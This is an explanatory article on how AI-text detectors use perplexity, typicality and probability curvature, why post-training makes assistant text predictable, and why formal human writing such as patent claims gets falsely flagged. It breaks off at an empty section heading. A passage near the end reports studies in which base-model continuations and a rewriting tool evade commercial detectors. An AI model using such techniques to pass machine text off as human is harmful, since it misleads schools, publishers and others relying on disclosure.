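# Detecting AI output by its predictability, and the cost to people who write predictably

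## What predictability means and how it is measured

AI detectors estimate whether a person or a generative model produced a text, a piece of code or an image. Many rely on the observation that generative models tend to produce more predictable work than people do. These detectors measure how well a language model predicts an item, and flag it as machine-made if the prediction is too good.

Some people also write predictably, and patent drafters more or less have to. Article 84 of the European Patent Convention requires claims, the numbered sentences that set out what a patent covers, to be clear and concise. In *The Perplexity Trap*, Banerjee (2026) ran three detectors on claims from 500 granted telecom patents, and each flagged more than 60% of the human-drafted claims as AI. When is predictability good evidence that a machine made something, and which people does it wrongly incriminate?

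### Surprisal and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The method of claim 1," a model trained on patents will put most of its probability on "wherein" and almost none on "giraffe". The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it.

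Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so the usual practice is to take logarithms. The surprisal of a token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the model gave it. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a token with probability 1/4 has 2 bits, and a token with probability 1/100 has about 6.6. Perplexity averages the surprisals over the N tokens of a text and then undoes the logarithm:

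perplexity = 2^(average surprisal in bits) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Natural logarithms with powers of e give the same number.

If a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their surprisals are 1, 2, 1 and 2 bits. The average is 1.5 bits, so the perplexity is 2^1.5, or about 2.8. This means the model predicted the text roughly as well as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. If the probabilities are instead 0.5, 0.01, 0.25 and 0.05, the average rises to about 3.5 bits and the perplexity to 11.2. Nearly half of the total surprisal comes from the token with probability 0.01. Replacing it with a token of probability 0.25 lowers the perplexity to 5.0, so one unlikely token can greatly change the perplexity of a short text.

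### Why the most probable sequence is untypical

A language model that samples at random from its own probabilities almost never writes the most probable text it can. The same is true of flipping a biased coin. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, but 100 flips will almost always include some tails.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Heads has a surprisal of 0.51 bits and tails 1.74 bits. The entropy of the coin is the surprisal to expect on average, with each outcome weighted by its own probability:

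H = −Σ p log₂ p = 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 0.88 bits per flip

If a coin that lands heads 70% of the time is flipped 20 times, the most probable single sequence, called the mode, is 20 heads. It is about 161 times as probable as any particular sequence of 14 heads and 6 tails. But it turns up only about once in 1,250 attempts, and a total of 14 heads is far more common because 14 heads and 6 tails can be arranged in 38,760 ways. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) uses the same coin and puts the combined probability of getting 13, 14 or 15 heads at over 53%.

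The all-heads sequence has an average surprisal of 0.51 bits per flip, well below the coin's entropy of 0.88, and the gap doesn't shrink with more flips. The typical set consists of the sequences whose average surprisal is within some small margin of the entropy. Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Locally Typical Sampling*, state the standard result that as sequences get longer, the typical set comes to contain nearly all of the probability, even though it often excludes the most probable sequence.

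The same thing happens with words. In an example from Aboulalaâ's *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), the most likely next word has a probability of 0.45 at every step. Seven top choices in a row then come up about once in 270 tries, and a hundred in a row essentially never. The most probable output can also be useless. Meister and colleagues cite translation experiments by Stahlberg and Byrne in which it was usually the empty string.

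A language model's entropy, unlike a coin's, changes with every token, because some contexts allow many plausible continuations and others hardly any. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) therefore average the entropies of the next-token distributions along the text. They prove that the average surprisal of a text, measured under the model that generated it, converges to this average entropy as the text gets longer. They call a text over-typical if its average surprisal is well below the average entropy, and under-typical if it is well above.

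### Probable, near the mode, or typical of its source

Calling a text "predictable" can mean three different things, and one can be true without the others. A text is probable if a given model assigns it a high probability, which for texts of equal length means a low perplexity. It is near the mode if it closely resembles the single most probable output. It is typical of its source if its average surprisal is close to the entropy of the process that produced it.

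Every sequence of 20 flips of a fair coin has the same probability, about one in a million. Each is therefore typical of the coin and tied for the mode, the most probable sequence, even though each is improbable. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, 20 heads in a row is the mode but is not typical.

Mudireddy and colleagues found similar splits in real prose when they scored it with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. An article from *Harper's Magazine* was clearly under-typical, as one might expect of human writing, but so was a text generated by ChatGPT. Evidently, being typical of one AI model is not the same as being typical of AI in general.

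An excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* was over-typical because its surprisal was even lower than the entropy of Llama's next-token distributions along it, which averaged only 0.11 bits. Llama had memorised the book from its training data. A rule that took low perplexity as proof of machine authorship would therefore misclassify the excerpt as machine-written. Yet Llama would be very unlikely to reproduce it by random sampling, since even with a 99% chance of matching each token, a sample should diverge from the text after about 100 tokens.

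That use of "over-typical" compares a text with the scoring model's own entropy. For detection, a text is over-typical when it is more predictable than human work of the same kind usually is. A patent claim should therefore be compared with other patent claims, because nearly any claim will look machine-written when compared with a magazine article.

The mathematics of the ideal detector makes the same demand. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the best possible score for a text x as a log-likelihood ratio:

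s(x) = log [ P_A(x) / P_H(x) ]

Here P_A(x) is the probability that the AI source produces exactly this text, and P_H(x) is the probability that the human source does. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (Smirnov, 2026) points out that a perplexity score alone keeps only a stand-in for the numerator and drops the denominator. Suppose legal drafting makes a phrase a thousand times more probable in patents than in general prose, whether an AI or a human writes them. The phrase then lowers the perplexity but leaves the ratio unchanged, so it is no evidence of which source wrote the patent.

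Nobody has P_H. Schnell argues that there is no single distribution of human prose to estimate, since a mathematician proving a lemma and a schoolchild taking an exam hardly draw from the same distribution. Any practical detector has to replace P_H in the ratio with something else, or do without it.

### The same text under different scoring models

Perplexity depends on both the text and the scoring model, which is the model whose probabilities the detector uses. The same text can be predictable under one scoring model and unpredictable under another.

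A toy model from Mudireddy and colleagues illustrates this numerically. The model has a vocabulary of two tokens and repeats the previous one with probability 0.9. When it scores text, it assigns an average of 0.47 bits per token to its own output and about 1.74 to a long sequence of fair coin flips. A model of a fair coin assigns exactly 1 bit to every token in the flips and in anything the repeating model generates, so it could not separate the two sources.

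The general rule is that when text comes from a source p and the scoring model is q, the expected surprisal is the cross-entropy:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the source's own entropy. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra surprisal caused by the mismatch between the source and the scoring model. For the coin flips above, 1.74 = 1 + 0.74. So a high perplexity alone can't show whether the writer was inventive or the scoring model is a poor fit for that sort of writing.

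The scoring model is often not the one that produced the text, because the person running the detector does not know which model that was or cannot get its probabilities. But Mireshghallah, Mattern and colleagues (2023), in *Smaller Language Models are Better Black-box Machine-Generated Text Detectors*, found that small and partly trained models were best at detecting text from many different generators. They also found that it mattered little whether the scoring model and the generator were similar in size or training data.

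Perplexity scores from different scoring models are not directly comparable, so each model needs its own cut-off. Even with a single scoring model, the right cut-off can depend on the kind of writing. *AI vs. Human* (2023) scored text with SciBERT, a model trained on scientific papers, and classified a scientific abstract as AI-written if its perplexity was below 2.6. Short wiki descriptions needed a cut-off of 4.6. A machine-written wiki description with a perplexity of 3.5 would pass as human under the cut-off for abstracts.

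### Thresholds and errors

Someone picks a perplexity threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores below it as machine-written. Suppose five machine texts have perplexities of 8, 11, 14, 17 and 21, and five human texts have perplexities of 12, 18, 22, 27 and 35.

| Measure | What it is | Threshold 15 | Threshold 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate | Share of machine-made items that the detector flags | 60% | 80% |
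| False-positive rate | Share of human-made items that the detector flags | 20% | 40% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random machine item scores as more machine-like than a random human one | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Raising the threshold catches one more machine text and wrongly flags one more person. To avoid flagging any people, the threshold has to drop to 12, and the detector then catches only two out of five machine texts. These quantities have other common names. Schnell uses sensitivity for the true-positive rate and specificity for the share of human texts not flagged. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reports the false-negative rate, the share of AI text that passes as human, which is one minus the true-positive rate.

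AUROC does not depend on the threshold. In the example, the machine text has the lower perplexity in 21 of the 25 possible pairs of one machine text and one human text, so the AUROC is 21/25 = 0.84. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A score falls below 0.5 when it ranks the texts in the wrong direction, even if it separates the two kinds of text well. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) tested perplexity detectors built on GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and the similar GPT-Neo models. Their scores ran in the wrong direction because the AI text had systematically lower perplexity than the human text. Flipping the scores gave an AUROC of about 0.91.

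AUROC can also compare two groups of people to check for bias. Smirnov measured how often a formal human essay looks more machine-like than an informal one. The result was 0.675 using plain average surprisal, whereas 0.5 would mean that neither kind of essay tends to look more machine-like.

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, so a detector with a good AUROC may still perform poorly at the strict thresholds a school or patent office would want. A false-positive rate describes one detector at one threshold on one kind of writing. *Style as a Confound* (2026) ran several detectors on the same academic texts, all from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have influenced them much, and found false-positive rates from under 1% to nearly 100%. Neither AUROC nor the false-positive rate gives the probability that a flagged text is machine-made, which also depends on how common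 machine-made texts are among the texts tested.

Some errors no detector can avoid. If human and machine texts are equally common, Schnell shows, the lowest possible average error rate is half the overlap between the two sources:

lowest error = ½ Σ min{P_A(x), P_H(x)}

The sum runs over all possible texts. An overlap of 0.3 would mean that even the best possible detector gets 15% of cases wrong. Longer texts can reduce the overlap because they contain more evidence, but a patent claim is normally a single sentence.

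## Why AI models write more predictably than people

A language model learns its probabilities by predicting text that people wrote. If it learned them perfectly, and software then drew every token at random from those probabilities, the output would be exactly as predictable as human writing and no detector could do better than guessing. Real systems depart from this ideal in decoding and post-training. In decoding, software picks tokens using the model's probabilities, usually avoiding the unlikely ones. Post-training turns a base model, which can only continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions.

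### Decoding cuts off unlikely tokens

At each step a model computes a raw score u, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A setting called the temperature, t, controls how far apart the scores push likely and unlikely tokens:

p(token) = exp(u_token / t) / Σ exp(u / t)

At a temperature t of 1, the model samples each token with its own probabilities. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/t and rescaling the results to add up to one. Suppose four tokens could come next, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.5, the power is 2, and the probabilities become 0.68, 0.25, 0.06 and 0.01.

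Top-k sampling is blunter: it discards everything except the k most probable tokens. With k = 2, only the top two tokens survive, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. A fixed k suits some contexts badly, because one sentence may allow hundreds of reasonable next words and another only one or two. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, therefore proposed nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, which lets the number of candidates vary. The nucleus V⁽ᵖ⁾ is the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen level p:

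Σ P(x | earlier tokens) ≥ p, summing over x in V⁽ᵖ⁾

The software then samples from the rescaled probabilities

P′(x) = P(x) / p′ if x is in V⁽ᵖ⁾, and 0 otherwise

where p′ is the total probability of the nucleus. With p = 0.9, the example keeps three tokens, since the top two reach only 0.8. Their probabilities rise to 0.526, 0.316 and 0.158. The fourth token had a surprisal of 4.3 bits, the highest of the four, and would have turned up once in 20 such steps. Now it never does.

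Developers cut off the tail because its tens of thousands of tokens, though each improbable, together come up quite often. If the tail holds 2% of the probability at each step, a 200-token passage would contain about four tokens from it, and one absurd word can make everything after it go wrong.

Holtzman and colleagues tested how each method affects predictability by having GPT-2 Large continue the openings of web documents and measuring the perplexity of the continuations under the same model.

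| Source of the text | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 |
| People | 12.38 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.13 |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.73 |

Beam search looks for the most probable text by extending several candidate continuations at once and keeping the best. With GPT-2, it produced bland prose that got stuck in loops, partly because the model gave a phrase a higher probability each time it recurred. Human text had more than eight times the perplexity of beam search output. People seldom wrote long runs of probable tokens before using less likely, more informative ones. Holtzman and colleagues conjectured that this is intrinsic to human language, citing the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers avoid stating the obvious. If so, text in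 which every word is easy to guess communicates poorly, however good the model that wrote it.

Results from 2019 with GPT-2, a small model, already show that decoding is only part of the explanation. GPT-2's text was more predictable than human text when decoding favored the most likely words, about as predictable with nucleus sampling at 0.95, and much less predictable when sampled from the full distribution.

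### Post-training and mode collapse

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference training, raters compare answers to the same prompt, and developers adjust the model towards the kind that raters liked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict the raters' choices and scores the model's answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers skip the reward model and train directly on the raters' comparisons.

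Models that have been through this process tend to give much the same answer repeatedly, a problem known as mode collapse. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It returned 42 in 78% of the calls. When they ruled out 42, it returned 37 in 52%. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found that 20 models kept reusing a few character names in their stories, such as Elara and Elias. Without any countermeasures, two characters drawn at random had the same name 7.3% of the time on average.

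Raising the temperature doesn't fix this, because the collapse is in the model's weights, before decoding starts. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it answered A every time. On some tasks of this kind, the top option's logit was more than 14 above the runner-up's. With that gap, a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, but the interface allows at most 2.

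### The typicality-bias account

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces mode collapse to the raters. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters therefore favour conventional text, even when a less conventional answer is just as good, preference training will teach the model to write conventionally.

The mathematics is short. Let x be a prompt, y an answer and π_ref(y | x) the probability that the base model gives that answer. Suppose the reward has one part for real quality and another for typicality:

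r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

The number α measures how much raters care about typicality. Standard RLHF looks for a new distribution π that maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β × D(π‖π_ref), for moving away from the base model. This problem has a known solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β )

Substituting the reward turns the typicality part into exp((α/β) log π_ref), which is just π_ref raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the π_ref already there gives

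π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(x, y) / β )

For any positive α, the power is greater than one. Among answers of equal quality, this has the same effect as lowering the temperature, except that it acts on whole answers and training makes it permanent.

Suppose the base model gives four equally good jokes probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. If α equals β, the power is 2 and the most likely joke's share rises to 68%. If α is four times β, the power is 5 and the share rises to 93%. Where one answer is better than the rest, the quality term can outweigh this effect. On this account, collapse should therefore be worst in tasks like joke-writing, where many answers are about equally good.

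*Verbalized Sampling* tests whether α is positive using HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among the dataset's 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 ± 0.07 using another's.

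This is good evidence that raters tend to give typical text higher scores, but weaker evidence of why or by how much. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may also be more probable, so raters may be responding to clarity. The estimates also use log-probabilities per token, while the formula needs the log-probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be used directly to predict how far a given model will collapse.

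### Rival explanations

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the predictability to the training objective. It argues that the pressure comes from maximising expected reward, while the penalty for leaving the base model works against it. Even with unbiased raters, if one answer earns a reward of 1.00 and another 0.99, a model maximises its average reward by always giving the first. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the model ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

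The choice of training examples matters too. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers released a copy after each training stage. They drew 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the version that reasons before answering, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's diversity and DPO removed another 4%. In the ordinary assistant version, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO another 23%. A version that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

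These findings fit poorly with both accounts above, because most of the loss of diversity came before Olmo's preference training, and reinforcement learning alone did little damage on average. But they don't refute either account. The fine-tuning examples for the reasoning version came from two other post-trained models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, which may have passed on their own lack of diversity. On grade-school maths problems, reinforcement learning also removed 37% of the base model's diversity from the assistant version. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this to a reward that concentrates probability on the dominant correct strategy.

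Jang and colleagues also found collapse without preference training. Mistral-7B-v0.3, whose developers describe supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, reproduced requested distributions much worse than its base model did. In OLMo-2, a predecessor of Olmo 3, the error grew at every stage of post-training. Extra training alone was not the cause, since a Qwen2.5 model trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text sampled about as well as the original base model.

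Sometimes a predictable pattern comes from a specific part of the training data. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite work by Hamilton and Mimno that traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

Fine-tuning need not narrow a model's output, as Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. They took four instruction-tuned models and trained them further on human survey answers and human solutions to programming problems. Beforehand, three of the four repeated survey answers between 1.6 and 2.9 times as often as people did. On programming, some models were less varied than the human solutions and others were more varied. With enough human examples, diversity moved towards the human level, whether it had started too low or too high. The effect of fine-tuning therefore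 depends heavily on its target, and assistants are usually trained to give a certain kind of good answer rather than to match the range of things people write.

These explanations can all be true at once, and the Olmo results suggest that how much each one contributes varies by model. None of them directly shows that any single text becomes easier to detect. Mode collapse is a lack of variety between answers, while a detector usually sees one text at a time. Stories written by Olmo's reasoning version became much more alike in meaning, but a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

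### Does post-training make text easier to detect?

Xu and Zubiaga (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on the Quality and Detectability*, tested this with Llama-7B, an early open model from Meta, as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after RLHF. At each stage, they mixed 100 machine texts with 100 human ones and ran two detectors, the commercial product GPTZero and the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT, which works from a model's probabilities. The table gives their AUROC.

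| Task and detector | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Following instructions, GPTZero | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Answering questions, Fast-DetectGPT | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Answering questions, GPTZero | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

When models responded to instructions, each stage of training made their output easier to detect. But when they answered questions from StackExchange, where many answers contain code, Fast-DetectGPT got worse at detecting their output at each stage, and GPTZero did about as well at the end as at the start.

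Output length confounds even the clear trend. Supervised fine-tuning tripled the average output length on the instruction task, RLHF increased it again, and both detectors generally do better on longer texts. The fine-tuning examples for that task also came from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, so Llama was partly learning to write like another AI. The experiment supports a link between post-training and detectability on one task, but it doesn't isolate preference training as the cause.

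### Base models look human to commercial detectors

*Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, May 2026) made a cleaner comparison. The researchers took 256 human-written and 256 AI-generated passages, including news, book excerpts, scientific abstracts and encyclopaedia text, and cut each one down to its first sentence. They had base and instruction-tuned versions of the same models continue from that sentence, then gave only the continuations to GPTZero and Pangram, two commercial detectors trained on labelled examples.

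With human-written openings, the detectors gave these average probabilities that a person had written the continuation:

| Model | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, base | 96.7% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 30.3% | 17.1% |

The gaps were similar with AI-generated openings and with a second model, Qwen3-8B. Continuations of human openings looked slightly more human than continuations of AI openings, but instruction tuning had a much larger effect.

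In a control experiment, Xu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned models further to predict the next token in ordinary web text. The models regained much of the human score they had lost, although nobody had trained them to fool a detector. Xu and colleagues also used the finding to build a rewriting tool.

In September 2026, Dhingra and Pruthi checked whether the result held for a newer detector, Pangram 4 (*Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*). They had six base models continue 30 openings written by an AI agent, for about 250 words each, and recorded the average share of each text that Pangram attributed to AI.

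| Base model | Average AI share | Texts labelled AI or mixed, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.417 | 14 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.282 | 10 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.267 | 8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.167 | 5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.085 | 3 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 0.033 | 1 |

Larger base models were harder to detect, which is expected if they imitate human text more closely. Dhingra and Pruthi suspect that Qwen3-8B fared worst because its developers mixed a lot of synthetic post-training data into its pretraining data. If so, even a base model can learn to write like an assistant. Llama-3-8B looked less human in this test than in May, but the detector and the openings had both changed, so the figures don't show how much Pangram improved.

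Dhingra and Pruthi also switched off nucleus sampling for OLMo-2-7B, and the number of texts that Pangram labelled AI or mixed rose from 8 to 12 in a sample of 30. The difference is small, but it gives no support to the idea that Pangram detects the absence of the unlikely tokens that nucleus sampling removes. If it did, restoring those tokens should have lowered the number.

The task also matters, and a base model's text may look human when the model continues a document but AI-written when it answers a question. When the same researchers gave OLMo-2-32B two worked examples and asked for a response rather than a continuation, Pangram 4's average AI share was 0.11 for stories, 0.60 for instruction-following tasks and 0.85 for health questions, where the worked examples were physicians' answers.

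GPTZero and Pangram thus seem to detect the habits of assistants more than machine origin, since they mostly miss text from the base models that assistants are made from. This conclusion applies to these particular detectors and the data they were trained on. Pangram's developers acknowledge that base-model text is outside the detector's scope. Dhingra and Pruthi urge detector companies to add such text to their training data, which might help detectors catch more of it.

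An assistant's habits do not necessarily make its writing predictable. Dhingra and Pruthi ran several detectors on 400 responses from an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Pangram 4 labelled 76% of them as AI and another 7% as mixed. Binoculars, a zero-shot detector that relies on language-model probabilities, flagged none at its published threshold. The features Pangram detected did not make the responses predictable enough for Binoculars to flag them.

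## How text detectors turn predictability into a verdict

Pangram and Binoculars gave different verdicts on the Opus 5 agent because they measure different things. Pangram is a classifier, a neural network trained on labelled examples. Binoculars, like other zero-shot detectors, needs no labelled examples and applies a threshold to a statistic. Zero-shot scores began with plain average surprisal, and researchers designed most of the later ones to fix a weakness in an earlier score.

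### Likelihood and rank

The mean log-likelihood of a text is its average surprisal with the sign reversed:

L(x) = (1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

A detector computes L with a scoring model and flags the text if L is above a threshold, which means flagging text with low perplexity. One weakness is that L does not distinguish an odd choice of word from a context in which no word is likely. After "Her favourite novel was", for example, even the most likely next word might have a probability of only 0.03, which is a surprisal of about 5 bits.

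Ranks avoid this problem. The scoring model orders all its tokens from most to least probable, and the rank rᵢ is the position of the actual token in that order. The first choice has rank 1 whether its probability is 0.03 or 0.99. The log-rank score averages the logarithms:

R(x) = (1/N) Σ log rᵢ

Here a low score is evidence of a machine.

Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush (2019) built *GLTR*, a visual aid that colours each word by its rank among the scoring model's candidates. Words in the top 10 are green, the rest of the top 100 are yellow, the rest of the top 1,000 are red, and all others are purple. The researchers assumed that most systems pick words from the top of the list, as top-k sampling does by design, so machine text should be mostly green and yellow.

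"GLTR: Statistical Detection and Visualization of Generated Text" tested this approach on 50 articles from each of six sources. Three sources were automatic: GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.7, GPT-2 limited to its top 40 tokens, and Heliograf, the *Washington Post*'s system for reporting local sports and elections. People wrote the other three, which were children's books, *New York Times* articles and scientific abstracts. GLTR colours each word by how highly a language model ranked it. A simple classifier that used the share of words in each colour band reached an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for average probability and 0.63 for word counts. The human texts used words outside GPT-2's top 100 about 2.4 times as often as the machine texts. People also chose unlikely words in places where the model gave most of the probability to a few others.

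Gehrmann and colleagues then asked 35 students to pick out the real texts. The students were right 54% of the time without the colours and 72% with them. Every student did the uncoloured round first and had a short tutorial before the coloured one, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Burstiness

A person can easily write one predictable sentence, and averaging predictability over a whole text hides how it varies within the text. GPTZero, which Edward Tian released in January 2023, therefore combined perplexity with burstiness. Tian's *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection* defines burstiness as how much writing patterns and perplexities vary over a document, and argues that people vary their sentences while models apply the same rule to every word.

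Tian gave no formula. *To Burst or Not to Burst* (2024) uses the coefficient of variation:

burstiness = standard deviation / mean

Suppose one text has four sentences with perplexities of 20, 22, 18 and 20, and another has 8, 45, 12 and 15. Both average 20, but the first has a burstiness of 0.07 and the second 0.73, so the second looks more human. *To Burst or Not to Burst* applies the same formula to individual tokens, because the predictability of human text also varies from token to token.

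The original GPTZero used burstiness as one of several features and set no fixed threshold for it. Its rule of thumb for users was that text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely than not to have been written by a person.

### Probability curvature

Subject matter also affects likelihood. An article full of rare surnames will have a low likelihood whoever wrote it. In *DetectGPT*, Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023) removed much of this effect by comparing each text's likelihood with that of slightly altered copies. They reasoned that text from a model sits near a local peak of that model's probability, where almost any small edit makes the text less probable. Edits to human text should raise the probability about as often as they lower it.

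The procedure needs a source model, which is the one suspected of writing the text, and a second model that fills gaps. The detector blanks out random two-word spans until 15% of the words are gone, and the gap-filling model, T5, replaces them. After 100 such copies, the source model scores the original x and every copy x̃:

d(x) = log p(x) − average of log p(x̃)

The detector divides d by the standard deviation of the copies' log-probabilities to get the final score, and flags the text if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the original has a log-probability of −300 and the copies average −320 with a standard deviation of 8. The score is 20/8 = 2.5, which suggests that a machine wrote the text. If the copies averaged −301, the score would be about 0.1. A text that used rare surnames more often might have a log-probability of −400, but its copies would mostly keep the surnames, so their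 log-probabilities would be similarly low.

On news articles from five models, DetectGPT averaged an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.87 for log-rank and 0.83 for mean log-likelihood. Its advantage was smaller on some other text, such as Wikipedia-style passages generated by GPT-NeoX, the largest of the five models, where DetectGPT reached 0.79 and log-rank 0.76.

These results assume that the detector can get probabilities from the very model that wrote the text. DetectGPT is also slow, since it has to score about a hundred copies of each text. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, replaced the rewritten copies with alternative tokens. At each position, the detector keeps the preceding text as it is and draws other tokens that the model could have chosen there. One pass through the model supplies all the probabilities, so 10,000 samples cost little more than one:

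d(x) = (log p(x) − μ̃) / σ̃

Here μ̃ and σ̃ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities of the sampled alternatives. In Bao and colleagues' speed test, the time fell from about 22 hours to 4 minutes. Average AUROC rose from 0.955 to 0.989 on text from five open models, when each text was scored by the model that wrote it. On text from ChatGPT and GPT-4, which another model had to score, it rose from 0.72 to 0.93.

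If the same model does both the sampling and the scoring, −μ̃ is the sum of its entropies along the text, and the numerator is the total entropy minus the total surprisal. Fast-DetectGPT therefore measures over-typicality as Mudireddy and colleagues define it. Each term is a much weaker detector alone. On the five open models, likelihood averaged an AUROC of 0.87, and entropy averaged 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

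Machine texts typically scored around 3 and human texts around 0. But text sampled from the scoring model's full distribution should also average 0, because its surprisal converges to the entropy. So when the same model generates and scores the text, the method can work only if decoding has pushed the text towards probable tokens.

### Discounting the prompt: Binoculars

A detector usually sees an answer without the prompt that led to it. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, call this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, the answer is predictable given the request. Without the request, a capybara at a telescope is very surprising, so the text has the high perplexity that detectors treat as a sign of human writing.

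Binoculars uses two closely related models to estimate how much surprise the context makes unavoidable. In the standard version, they are Falcon-7B, a base model, and Falcon-7B-Instruct, its instruction-tuned version. Let p be the probabilities from the base model and q those from the instruction-tuned one. The score divides the log-perplexity of the text by a quantity called the log cross-perplexity:

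log PPL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log q(xᵢ)

log X-PPL = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The inner sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and all probabilities are conditional on the text so far. The numerator is the average surprisal of the tokens in the text. The denominator is the average surprisal expected if base Falcon had sampled each next token from its own probabilities. A strange context raises both, so the ratio mostly cancels its effect. The detector flags a text as machine-made if B is below 0.901, the threshold Hans and colleagues set.

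"Spotting LLMs with Binoculars" illustrates the method with GPT-4's answer to the capybara request, which describes a "Dr. Capy Cosmos" whose research astounds the scientific community. The answer's log-perplexity is 2.20, well above the average for both human and machine text, so a raw perplexity threshold would classify it as human. Its Binoculars score is 0.73, which implies a log cross-perplexity of about 2.20/0.73 = 3.01. The passage is surprising, but much less so than base Falcon's own choices would have been in the same places. To be classified as human, it would have needed a log-perplexity above 0.901 × 3.01, or about 2.71. DetectGPT gave the passage 0.14, just below its threshold of 0.17, so it classified the passage as human. GPTZero put the chance of AI authorship at 49.71%.

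In tests on news, creative writing and student essays, Binoculars detected more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. Asking a Llama model to write like a pirate lowered the detection rate by one percentage point. Human writing scored about 1 on average and random strings of tokens about 1.35, so Binoculars would classify gibberish as human. Text sampled from base Falcon's full distribution would average about 1, as human writing does, because the score's numerator and denominator would have the same expected value.

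The ratio can still misclassify memorised text. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and three of the 11 famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell on the machine side of the threshold. They argue that this is consistent with how the detector works, since a language model is likely to produce such text, but that explanation is little help to anyone who wants to know who wrote the text.

The Falcon models date from 2023, and newer generators may not resemble them. *SPADE* (2026) therefore also runs Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT with pairs of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. It also includes NTS, a 2026 zero-shot method that scores a text at a high and a low temperature and uses the difference. In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that open-source detectors did very poorly on scientific abstracts, paper reviews and product reviews from recent models, which they attributed to the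 age of the detectors' scoring models. Most of these researchers work for GPTZero, which sells a competing product, but their explanation would fit Binoculars' failure to flag any of the Opus 5 responses.

### Variation in surprisal and the effect of shuffling

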